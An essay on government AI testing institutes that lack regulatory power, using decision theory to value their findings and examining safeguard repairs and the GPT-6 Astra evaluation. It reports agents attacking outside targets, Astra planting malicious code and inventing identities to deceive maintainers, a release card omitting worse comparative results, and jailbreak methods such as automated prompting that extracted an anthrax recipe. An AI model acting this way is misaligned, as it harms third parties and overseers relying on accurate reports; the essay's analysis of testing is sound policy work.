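# The value of information held by AI institutes that lack regulatory power

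## What do AI institutes do, and which decisions are out of their hands?

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month, and The New York Times reported in 2026 that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar bodies. The institutes mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and in Britain and the United States the company decides when to release one.

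So an institute can learn that a model is dangerous and have no way to stop its release. Information is useful to someone with a choice to make, and the choice that seems to matter most here, whether to release the model, belongs to somebody else. Any value has to come through the other people who hear of the finding, so estimating it requires knowing who they are and what each of them can decide.

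On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the country's institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published the next day, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. No British law written for AI models lets him or the institute require companies to be transparent or accept evaluation.

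The institutes lack regulatory power by design. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical bodies inside government, had a mandate tied to the safety of advanced AI, and lacked regulatory powers. Their main work was evaluations, alongside research, standards and international cooperation. Some critics already thought the institutes too specialised, or redundant beside existing agencies. Since then the British and American bodies have dropped "safety" from their names and moved closer to national security, but neither has gained regulatory powers.

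### The British institute

The UK government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 out of its Frontier AI Taskforce, launched earlier that year, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and its tasks as evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The government wanted the state to do the testing because nobody outside the companies could verify the companies' own results, and because only governments hold the secret knowledge that some national-security tests require.

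The government also wrote that the institute is "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It would also not designate any system as safe, because an evaluation may miss the limits of what a system can do. Ministers hoped the institute would be useful by helping governments and companies make better-informed decisions and by giving early warning of the worst risks.

The AI Security Institute is large for a body of this kind. It says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The New York Times gave a lower staff count, roughly 100 employees in all, and reported £360 million in government backing. The autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK. The institute also has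 ready access to the top of government. Jade Leung, who had been both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Its directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham by letter before he spoke to MPs, and they published the letter at his request as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

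Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. The institute looks at whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it can copy itself or evade control, how well it persuades people, and how easily its safeguards break. The New York Times watched four researchers test a chatbot's safeguards. They asked it for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The researchers tell the developer about such weaknesses, and its staff try to fix them and report back. According to the newspaper, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

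UK AISI's access depends on developers' consent. The institute describes that access as privileged and says it extends to the companies' "development approaches", whereas The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These accounts seem to conflict, though the companies may well share something about their methods while keeping the details of training to themselves. A developer that shares one model can also withhold the next. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws, and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test it. Later that year the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.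 This second-hand account gives no reason for the refusal, which the institute had no legal power to prevent.

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. It has neither access powers (legal powers to make a developer hand over a model or information for testing) nor stopping powers (legal powers to delay, restrict or forbid a model's training or release). Several proposals in 2026 would change this. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, a UK Parliament committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments are still enough.

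### The American centre

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order did not change the technology's legal definition. The center is still better known as CAISI.

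CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

CAISI still learns a good deal about frontier models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated to fit the new administration's policy. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first such agreements in 2024. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that government evaluators may test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and that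 specialists from other agencies may take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the model can do rather than how well it refuses. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. No statute required any company to sign, and CAISI has no power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

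The audience for CAISI's findings is changing. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in that story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because the move brings the findings closer to people who can act on them and gives those people more say over who else sees them. The centre has already stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. It still drafts guidance, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for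 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which in November invited public comment on how to measure the extra ability that a model gives its user.

### The European AI Office

In some other industries, the same body gathers safety information and regulates. The US road-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the standards that carmakers must meet. The closest equivalent in AI is the European AI Office, which enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The European Commission set it up in 2024 and planned to staff it with about 140 people.

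Those powers came into force on 2 August 2026 and give the Office both access powers and stopping powers. The Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents and information from a developer. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model and its source code for that purpose. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

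Even the EU AI Office's powers have limits. The EU AI Act does not require developers to get approval before they release a general-purpose model, and the power to withdraw a model matters less once copies are in circulation. The Office can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company in California from training it or using it in-house.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the American government a formal procedure for seeing models early, based on their cyber capabilities, but no veto. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold on a classified benchmark, which NIST helps to build, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If its developer has chosen to take part, the government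 asks for access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to its first outside users, or "trusted partners", whom the agencies help to choose.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump rejected a draft in May that would have allowed 90 days of access rather than 30, and that an early unsigned version would have made the vetting compulsory. Under section three, nothing in the signed order authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits. After the 30 days, the developer may release the model whatever the agencies have found.

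In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise outside the agency can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, act as assessors and leave the final decision to the agencies. The order's threshold also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping with pathogens would fall outside it. Because the threshold is secret, most of the people who might act on a result will not learn that there was one.

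### Who can act on a finding

A finding about a model can reach at least seven kinds of decision-maker, each with a different choice to make.

| Who hears of it | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| Developer | Whether, when and to whom to release the model; which safeguards to add; whether to let an institute test it at all |
| Minister | Whether to propose a law, spend money, issue a warning or raise the matter abroad |
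| Security agency | Which threats to watch for and which weaknesses to disclose; in the United States, which models count as covered |
| Regulator | What the firms it oversees may do with AI; in the EU, whether a model may stay on the market |
| Operator of a critical system, such as a hospital or a bank | How fast to repair its software, what to disconnect, how much to spend on defence |
| Other governments | Their own laws, defences and conditions for market access |
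| The public | Which products to use, what precautions to take, how to vote |

In Britain and the United States, the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos from the public, and neither government had an AI law that could have forced it to. Governments do have other, less targeted powers. Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Such a ban can hurt a company badly, but it does not control what the company releases to everyone else.

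Most of the other choices in the table concern what happens after a release. In April, after UK AISI had reported that Mythos was far more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, two British ministers warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models could do work that used to require rare expertise. Burnham's measures in November were of the same kind. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and said the government would pass a cyber security bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

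A warning can be useful to operators of critical systems even if the model is released, because it gives them time to prepare. The institute found that, on cyber tasks, two recent Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged four to seven months behind the best closed models. A hospital that learns in April what a closed model can do has some idea of what an attacker could be running on his own machines by the autumn. Executive Order 14409 also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

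Other governments matter because the knowledge and the authority are in different countries. The best-funded institute is British, while most of the leading developers are American, and the EU has legal powers over models that Britain and the United States lack. The US government has the most direct authority over the American developers, but has ruled out using the June order to license them. A British finding may therefore have more effect in the EU or the United States than in Britain, if it reaches officials there. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries.

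Individual members of the public control the least, though the advice they get can be concrete. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* recounts that in the week of Burnham's warning, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that people open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. People can act only on the information that reaches them, and much does not. UK AISI shares some of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods.

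## How is information valued, and when is it worth nothing?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, defines the value of a piece of information as how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning it before choosing. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the main formulas for business problems, such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts when some may be defective. The subject takes its name from a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard of Stanford, "Information Value Theory". Although Raiffa and Schlaifer published the formulas first, *The Value of Information in War* credits Howard with inventing the theory.

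The batch of parts is a good model for an AI institute because the inspector who samples the parts can be a different person from the manager who accepts or rejects them. It is easiest to start with one person doing both jobs and separate the roles afterwards.

### A release decision in invented units

Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cause a loss of 1,000 units, counting the harm to everyone. Delaying the release to find and fix the flaw would cause a loss of 150, whether or not there is one. Releasing a sound model would cause no loss. The numbers are invented, and the units can stand for anything the decision-maker cares about. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example of a unit other than money, a clinic director counts patients cured.

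With no test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 100 (10% of 1,000) and delaying it has a loss of 150, so releasing is better. Delaying would be better if the chance of a flaw were above 15%, because 15% of 1,000 is 150. This 15% is the decision threshold, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the breakeven value.

Now suppose someone could tell the developer for certain whether the model has the flaw. Howard imagined a clairvoyant and asked how much one should be willing to pay him. Nine times out of ten he would report that the model is sound, and the developer would release it, as it would have anyway. One time in ten he would report a flaw, and the developer would pay 150 for a delay instead of losing 1,000. The expected loss falls from 100 to 15, so perfect information is worth 85.

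Real tests make mistakes. Take one that catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. If the developer had 1,000 models like this one, the results would look like this on average:

| | Test raises an alarm | Test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed models | 80 | 20 |
| 900 sound models | 90 | 810 |

After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is 80 out of 170, or 47%. That is far above the threshold, so the developer should delay. If the test finds nothing, the chance is 20 out of 830, or 2.4%, and the developer should release. Over all 1,000 models, the developer loses 25,500 units from 170 delays and 20,000 from 20 flawed releases, or 45.5 per model. Without the test it would lose 100 per model, so the test is worth 54.5 per model.

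The test in this example is valuable even though more than half of its alarms are false, because a needless delay does much less harm than a flawed release.

### The formulas

To write this in general, let L(a, w) be the loss from taking action a when the true state of the world is w. E means the average over what might be true, weighted by probability, and "min over a" means the loss from whichever action does best. Then:

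Expected value of perfect information = min over a of E[L(a, w)] − E[min over a of L(a, w)]

The term before the minus sign is the loss from the best single action chosen without knowing the state, which is 100 in the example. The term after it is the average loss when one can choose the best action for each state, which is 15. Raiffa and Schlaifer maximise gains, but they show that minimising losses gives the same answer.

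For an imperfect test, call the result z and its probability P(z). Then:

Expected value of sample information = min over a of E[L(a, w)] − sum over z of P(z) × min over a of E[L(a, w) given z]

In the example this is 100 − (0.17 × 150 + 0.83 × 24.1) = 54.5. If the test costs 20 units to run, its net gain is 54.5 − 20 = 34.5. Perfect information would be worth 85 in this decision, so no test is worth more than that.

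Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguish the value of a test before it is run from the value of a particular result. An alarm saves the developer 320.6, because releasing the model would then have an expected loss of 470.6 and delaying it would lose 150. A clean result saves nothing, because the developer would have released the model anyway. The test raises an alarm 17% of the time, so its value before it is run is again 54.5.

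Even this quite valuable test leaves the decision unchanged 83% of the time, and five evaluations in a row with it would raise no alarm about 39% of the time. So if none of an institute's last five evaluations changed a release, they may still have been worth doing.

### When no result could change the choice

The example depends on where the developer starts. Here is the same test with the same costs, but with different chances of a flaw.

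| Chance of a flaw before testing | Choice without the test | Choice after an alarm | Choice if the test finds nothing | Value of perfect information | Value of this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | Release | Release | 8.5 | 0 |
| 10% | Release | Delay | Release | 85 | 54.5 |
| 15% | Either | Delay | Release | 127.5 | 89.25 |
| 30% | Delay | Delay | Release | 105 | 43.5 |
| 60% | Delay | Delay | Delay | 60 | 0 |

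If the chance of a flaw starts at 1%, an alarm raises it to 7.5%, which is still below the threshold for delay, so the developer should release anyway. If it starts at 60%, a test that finds nothing lowers it to 25%, and the developer should still delay. This test has value only if the starting chance is between about 2% and 44%. Outside that range, even an accurate and alarming result is worth nothing for this decision, because it doesn't change what the developer should do.

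The value is highest at 15%, where the developer has no idea whether to release or delay. That seems right, because people who have already made up their minds on good evidence have less use for more of it. An institute's tests could also be valuable for reassurance. In the 30% row, the developer would delay without the test, so all of the gain comes from releasing models that would otherwise have been delayed.

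A more accurate test might still be worth running where the last column shows zero, because perfect information is worth 8.5 even at 1%.

A test is also worth nothing if everyone already knows what the result will be. The British institute has reportedly found major gaps in every leading model so far, so a developer learns very little from hearing that the next test found one too. The useful part of the report is the description of the gap, which the developer can use to repair it.

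### Which of two tests is better?

An institute with limited staff has to choose which tests to run, and sometimes one test is simply better than another. The mathematician David Blackwell defined one experiment as more informative than another if every decision-maker would prefer it, whatever their stakes and prior beliefs. He proved that this happens exactly when the worse experiment is a garbled version of the better one, meaning that one could reproduce its results by adding random noise to the better one's.

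*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when a question has two possible answers, such as whether a model is flawed or sound, tests can be compared by how often they make two kinds of error, in this case missed flaws and false alarms. A test that makes fewer of both is better for everybody. But when one test misses fewer flaws and the other raises fewer false alarms, the better choice often depends on who is using it.

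A more sensitive test might catch 95% of flaws but raise a false alarm on 40% of sound models. For the developer in the example, this test is worth only 26.75, about half as much as the original. If a flawed release would cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold for delaying falls to 1.5%, and without any test the developer should delay. The original test is then worthless, because even when it finds nothing the chance of a flaw is still 2.4%. When the more sensitive test finds nothing, the chance is 0.9%, which is low enough to release, so that test is worth 31.75.

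Economists have tried to rank the pairs that Blackwell's definition leaves unranked. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) gives a ranking that agrees with his wherever his applies and can serve as a second criterion where it doesn't. This may help an institute that has no idea how likely a flaw is. But a company worried about delay and a government worried about catastrophe can still reasonably want different tests from the same institute.

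### Why free information cannot hurt someone who decides alone

In these examples the value of a test is sometimes zero but never negative. This general result is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a 1967 note. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should bother to collect more evidence if a probability is always relative to some body of evidence. Good answered that a rational person who can get evidence for free always expects to do at least as well by getting it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of this result in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof in the 1920s, which was published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

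The release example is enough to show how the proof works. The table splits the expected loss from each action by test result.

| | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (17% of the time) | 80 | 25.5 |
| Nothing found (83% of the time) | 20 | 124.5 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

Someone who decides without the test has to pick one column, and the best column costs 100. Someone who waits for the result can pick the smaller number in each row, which costs 25.5 + 20 = 45.5. Choosing row by row can never cost more than sticking to one column. It costs the same only if one column is at least as good as any other in every row, in which case no result would have changed the decision.

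In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. The information must be free. Getting it must not change the thing one wants to know about. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms cites, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The decision-maker must also be certain that, after seeing the result, he will revise his beliefs correctly and choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but then picks the worst option, and who might be better off without the information if he knew this about himself.

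There is some disagreement about how much these conditions matter. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without them. Wheeler describes a common reply that apparent exceptions always involve a hidden downside to learning, which only needs to be added to the calculation. Good's theorem also fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where an action's value depends partly on what it indicates about how things already stand, but this doesn't affect the release example.

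Of the conditions in Good's theorem, choosing the best action is the one that fails for an AI institute. The theorem is about one person who learns something and then acts on it, but in Britain and the United States the institute learns something and the developer acts. The institute has no guarantee that the developer will believe the result, or that what is best for the developer is best for anyone else. It is a little like Skyrms' loser, in that it cannot count on its finding leading to a good choice.

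### What the information is worth to those who receive it

The formulas give a value of zero when applied to the institute itself. An institute that can neither delay nor forbid a release can only let it happen, so no finding can change what it does about the release. The information is worth 54.5 only if the alarm reaches someone who can delay the model and that person delays it.

The value of the test depends on the probability, q, that the developer heeds it. Heeding the test reduces the expected loss from 100 to 45.5, while ignoring it leaves the loss at 100. The test is therefore worth 54.5 × q, or 10.9 if q is 20%. If it costs 20 to run, it is worth running only if q is above about 37%.

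An institute whose advice people often ignore may therefore gain more from getting people to act on it than from building better tests. At 20% uptake, replacing the existing test with a perfect one would add 6.1 units of value, while keeping the existing test and raising uptake to 40% would add 10.9.

The simple formula assumes that the developer is equally likely to heed true and false alarms. In practice, a developer can investigate a warning and may find that nothing is wrong. If the developer acted on every true alarm and could spot every false one without any loss, the test would be worth 68 rather than 54.5. Each true alarm it heeds saves 850 and each false one loses 150, so the developer would do worse than with no test only if more than 85% of the alarms it acted on were false.

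A developer can ignore a good test without being careless or irrational. Suppose it bears the whole cost of a delay but only a share, s, of the harm from a flawed release, through lawsuits or lost customers, while other people bear the rest. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is 47%, so releasing the model has an expected cost to the developer of about 471 × s. Delaying costs it 150. A purely selfish developer should therefore delay only if s is above 150/471, or about 32%.

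At a share of 30%, the developer believes the alarm and expects to lose 141 by releasing, but still releases. Good's theorem holds for the developer, since the free test did it no harm. However, the test has no value to the developer and therefore none to the public, which would have gained 54.5 if the developer had delayed.

Even a developer that acts on the test result may undervalue the test. If the developer's share is 50%, the test saves it only 14.5 but saves everyone together 54.5. If the test cost 20, a company acting in its own interest wouldn't pay for it, although it would be well worth the money overall. This is a reasonable argument for governments to pay for testing even where they can't act on the results.

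An institute can lower the 32% threshold without any new legal powers. If it cut false alarms from 10% to 2%, an alarm would be more convincing, and a developer with a share of just over 18% would heed it. With perfect information, the share would need to be only 15%. The institute could also reduce the cost of acting on a warning. The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker has the same options after the test as before, but a report that describes the flaw can add the option of a quick repair. If that brought the cost of a delay after an alarm down from 150 to 50, a share of about 11% would be enough. UK AISI already tells developers which weaknesses it found, and on this reasoning the detail in those reports could matter as much as the verdict.

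A finding might also affect decisions other than release. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 units of harm would fall on 20 hospitals, 20 units each, and that each hospital could avoid its loss by spending 5 on better defences. A hospital should prepare if the chance that it faces a flawed model is above 25%, so at 10% it should do nothing. If the institute's alarm raises the chance to 47% and the developer releases the model anyway, the hospital should prepare. The test is then worth 0.75 to each hospital and 15 in total, even though it did not affect the release.

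If the hospitals wait to see what the developer does, and each of them heeds the alarm with probability r, the whole value is:

54.5 × q + 15 × r × (1 − q)

With uptake of 20% by the developer and 50% by the hospitals, the test is worth 16.9, less than a third of what it would be worth if the developer always acted on the result. Over a third of that 16.9 comes from the hospitals, which had no say in the release.

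An institute's information must be valued by its effect on its recipients' decisions, not on the institute's own. This requires knowing who the recipients are, what they can decide, what would make them want to act, and how likely they are to act. A hospital's threshold for acting differs from a developer's, so the same result can be useless to one and valuable to the other.

Military intelligence agencies faced this problem long before AI institutes did, since the people who collect intelligence usually don't decide how to use it. In *A Value for Information*, an article the CIA later released, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or the exact number of Soviet missile interceptors. He proposed a way to measure this because the answers help determine which collection systems to buy and how to use them. An AI institute deciding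 whether to spend the next month studying cyberattacks or pathogens faces the same kind of question.

The calculations above assume that everyone knows how accurate the test is. If it is less accurate than they believe, they can end up worse off than with no test.

### Is knowledge worth something even if nobody acts on it?

Many people would resist the idea that a true and important finding can be worth nothing. Astronomers study distant galaxies without a decision in mind, and few people think they are wasting their time. Skyrms begins by allowing that knowledge may be an end in itself, then turns to its use in decisions. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, distinguishes the pragmatic value of information from its epistemic value, which concerns how good one's beliefs are, whatever one does with them.

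This seems right for some of the institutes' work. Published research on how AI models behave helps people understand a strange new technology. The argument is much weaker for the results of pre-deployment tests, many of which only a few officials and company staff will ever see, and which concern models that will be out of date within a year or so. It also doesn't help in choosing between tests. And governments set up these institutes for practical purposes. The British government said it hoped for better-informed decisions and early warning, so it is fair to judge its institute by whether it provides them.

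A better objection is that nobody can list all the decisions in advance. *The Importance of Being Unsure* gives the example of a person who can do only A or B, where A is better whatever the facts are. Information about the facts has no value for that choice. The same information might become valuable if the person gained a third option, C, that is better than A only in some circumstances, or came to care about different things, or faced a different problem.

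Whether a finding is worth nothing depends on which people are considered and what they can do. A test result on a model already on sale can't affect the decision to release it, but it might matter a great deal if a law later gave a minister the power to recall models. Putting off an irreversible step also brings a gain when one expects to learn more in the meantime. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, and it is important if regulation is on its way.

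But almost any fact could turn out to be useful someday, so that possibility alone can't justify the cost of a test. The formula should include the future decision alongside the present ones, weighted by its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister gets a recall power while the model is still in use, and that the finding would then be worth 200. That adds 20 to its value today, before allowing for the chance that the minister ignores it. Anyone who defends a finding on these grounds should be able to say roughly what the decision would be, who would make it and how likely it is to come up.

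## Which decisions have the institutes' findings changed?

To judge what a real finding was worth, we need to know what the institute found, who could act on it, what they would have done without it, and what happened afterwards. What they would have done without it is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe a company releasing the same model both with and without an institute's report.

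Most of the people who can describe the institutes' influence also have a stake in how it is judged. Developers like to say that government experts have tested their models, and governments want to show that they spent the money well. Many of the results are also confidential. In the cases with good public evidence, findings have led developers to repair their safeguards but have not visibly changed whether or when a model was released. One government order did take models off the market, but it came from an export-control office, and the public record does not establish whose tests led to it.

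### Repairs to safeguards

The most detailed account of a repair is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Over the previous year, the company had let both institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its safety rules). The institutes tested several versions, some of them before Anthropic released the models the system protected, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them unprotected copies of its models, documents on how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' real-time scores.

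The testers found a flaw that let an attacker get past the classifiers completely, and Anthropic patched it. They also found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different forbidden requests. Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Other findings led it to improve how it detects disguised requests. When Anthropic published the account, it was still working on the testers' latest universal jailbreak, which they had produced by having an automated system improve a weaker one.

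Anthropic could act on all of these findings without holding back a product. Fixing a classifier is a small enough step that even a fairly selfish developer in the release example would take it.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. It covers joint testing of safeguards and describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf.

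Both governments endorsed these accounts but added little evidence of their own. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts for details, and NIST (2025) cites the same posts when it credits CAISI with "concrete security improvements". So the evidence for the repairs is mostly the companies' own statements. I still believe the flaws existed, because a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product. Anthropic has more reason to exaggerate how well it fixed them, and outsiders can't check its judgement that the institutes "materially improved the security of our systems".

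It is also unclear how many of these flaws the companies would have found anyway. Anthropic pays members of the public for reporting jailbreaks and hires specialist teams to look for them. OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, shows how much a developer can now do for itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes four private organisations that attacked the safeguards and could see which layer had blocked each attack. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The company's automated searches found new jailbreaks, which it then worked to block. One part of that effort used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours of computing.

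A company that tests this much would probably have found some of the flaws the institutes reported eventually. In those cases, the value of the institute's report is the time it saved. Suppose an open flaw causes 2 units of harm a week. If the company's own testers would have found it ten weeks later, the report is worth 20 units. If a member of the public would have reported it within three days, the report is worth less than 1. The most valuable findings would be flaws that only a hostile government's experts would otherwise have found. Anthropic says that national security knowledge helps government testers look for particular kinds of attack, so they may have found some flaws of this kind.

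One measure of how safeguards have changed is the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak. It rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the institute's parent department, DSIT, that summarised two years of tests. Safeguards got better, but developers were already working on them, so the figure doesn't show how much the institute contributed. Protection also varied between companies. Comparing companies that gave the institute deep access with those that gave it little would help, but the institute and the companies keep the necessary details private.

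The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed more than this in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, where he described the work as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used". That is true of some vulnerabilities, but Anthropic wrote that government testers found flaws both before and after deployment. The gain in hours may not last, because two months after the press release UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

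### GPT-6 Astra

Acting on UK AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra could have cost OpenAI much more, because it might have meant delaying a release. Before OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, the institute tested it on difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system.

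The AI Security Institute wanted to see whether Astra would leave the exercise and attack outsiders, as AI agents had recently done in real incidents. One of these happened during the institute's own testing, where it found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise.

In some of the simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. The results appeared first in OpenAI's system card on the day of release, then in the institute's own post on 28 September, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarised.

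| Where the figure appeared | Model | Instructions | Runs in which the model attacked outside targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Did not mention internet access | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| OpenAI, 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | More explicitly ruled out internet access | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Help Net Security, 29 September | GPT-6 Astra | Main version of the test | 29.2% |
| Help Net Security, 29 September | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model | Main version of the test | 6.3% |
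| Help Net Security, 29 September | GPT-5.5, an older model | Main version of the test | None |

The 12% and 29.2% figures probably come from different sets of runs, because the institute was still doing follow-up experiments when the card came out. Either way, OpenAI knew about the behaviour before it released Astra, although the institute didn't publish its own post until 25 days later.

There is no public sign that the finding changed the release or its terms. OpenAI had already decided to be careful with Astra for its own reasons. In August, it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stronger security controls and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. After its own experts watched Astra break into a browser and a well-protected operating system, OpenAI concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company required safeguards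 against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, so it was already preparing for the kind of behaviour that UK AISI saw.

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the released version refused requests such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI also extended a monitoring system to outside users. The system can pause or end a conversation when the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. In the card, OpenAI attributes these safeguards to its experience of using Astra internally.

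The finding did bear on OpenAI's stated reason for releasing Astra. The company had found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote that it was still confident in the release because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra was several times more likely than Sol to break them. But the card's summary of the institute's results gave figures only for Astra, so readers on release day could not see that it had done worse than Sol.

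In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that in its own test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, pointed out that the announcement left out the independent results. The two sets of results could both be accurate, because the tests used different situations. OpenAI had modelled its test on the Hugging Face attack. Six days after the release, when the institute had already found a setting where Astra failed, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

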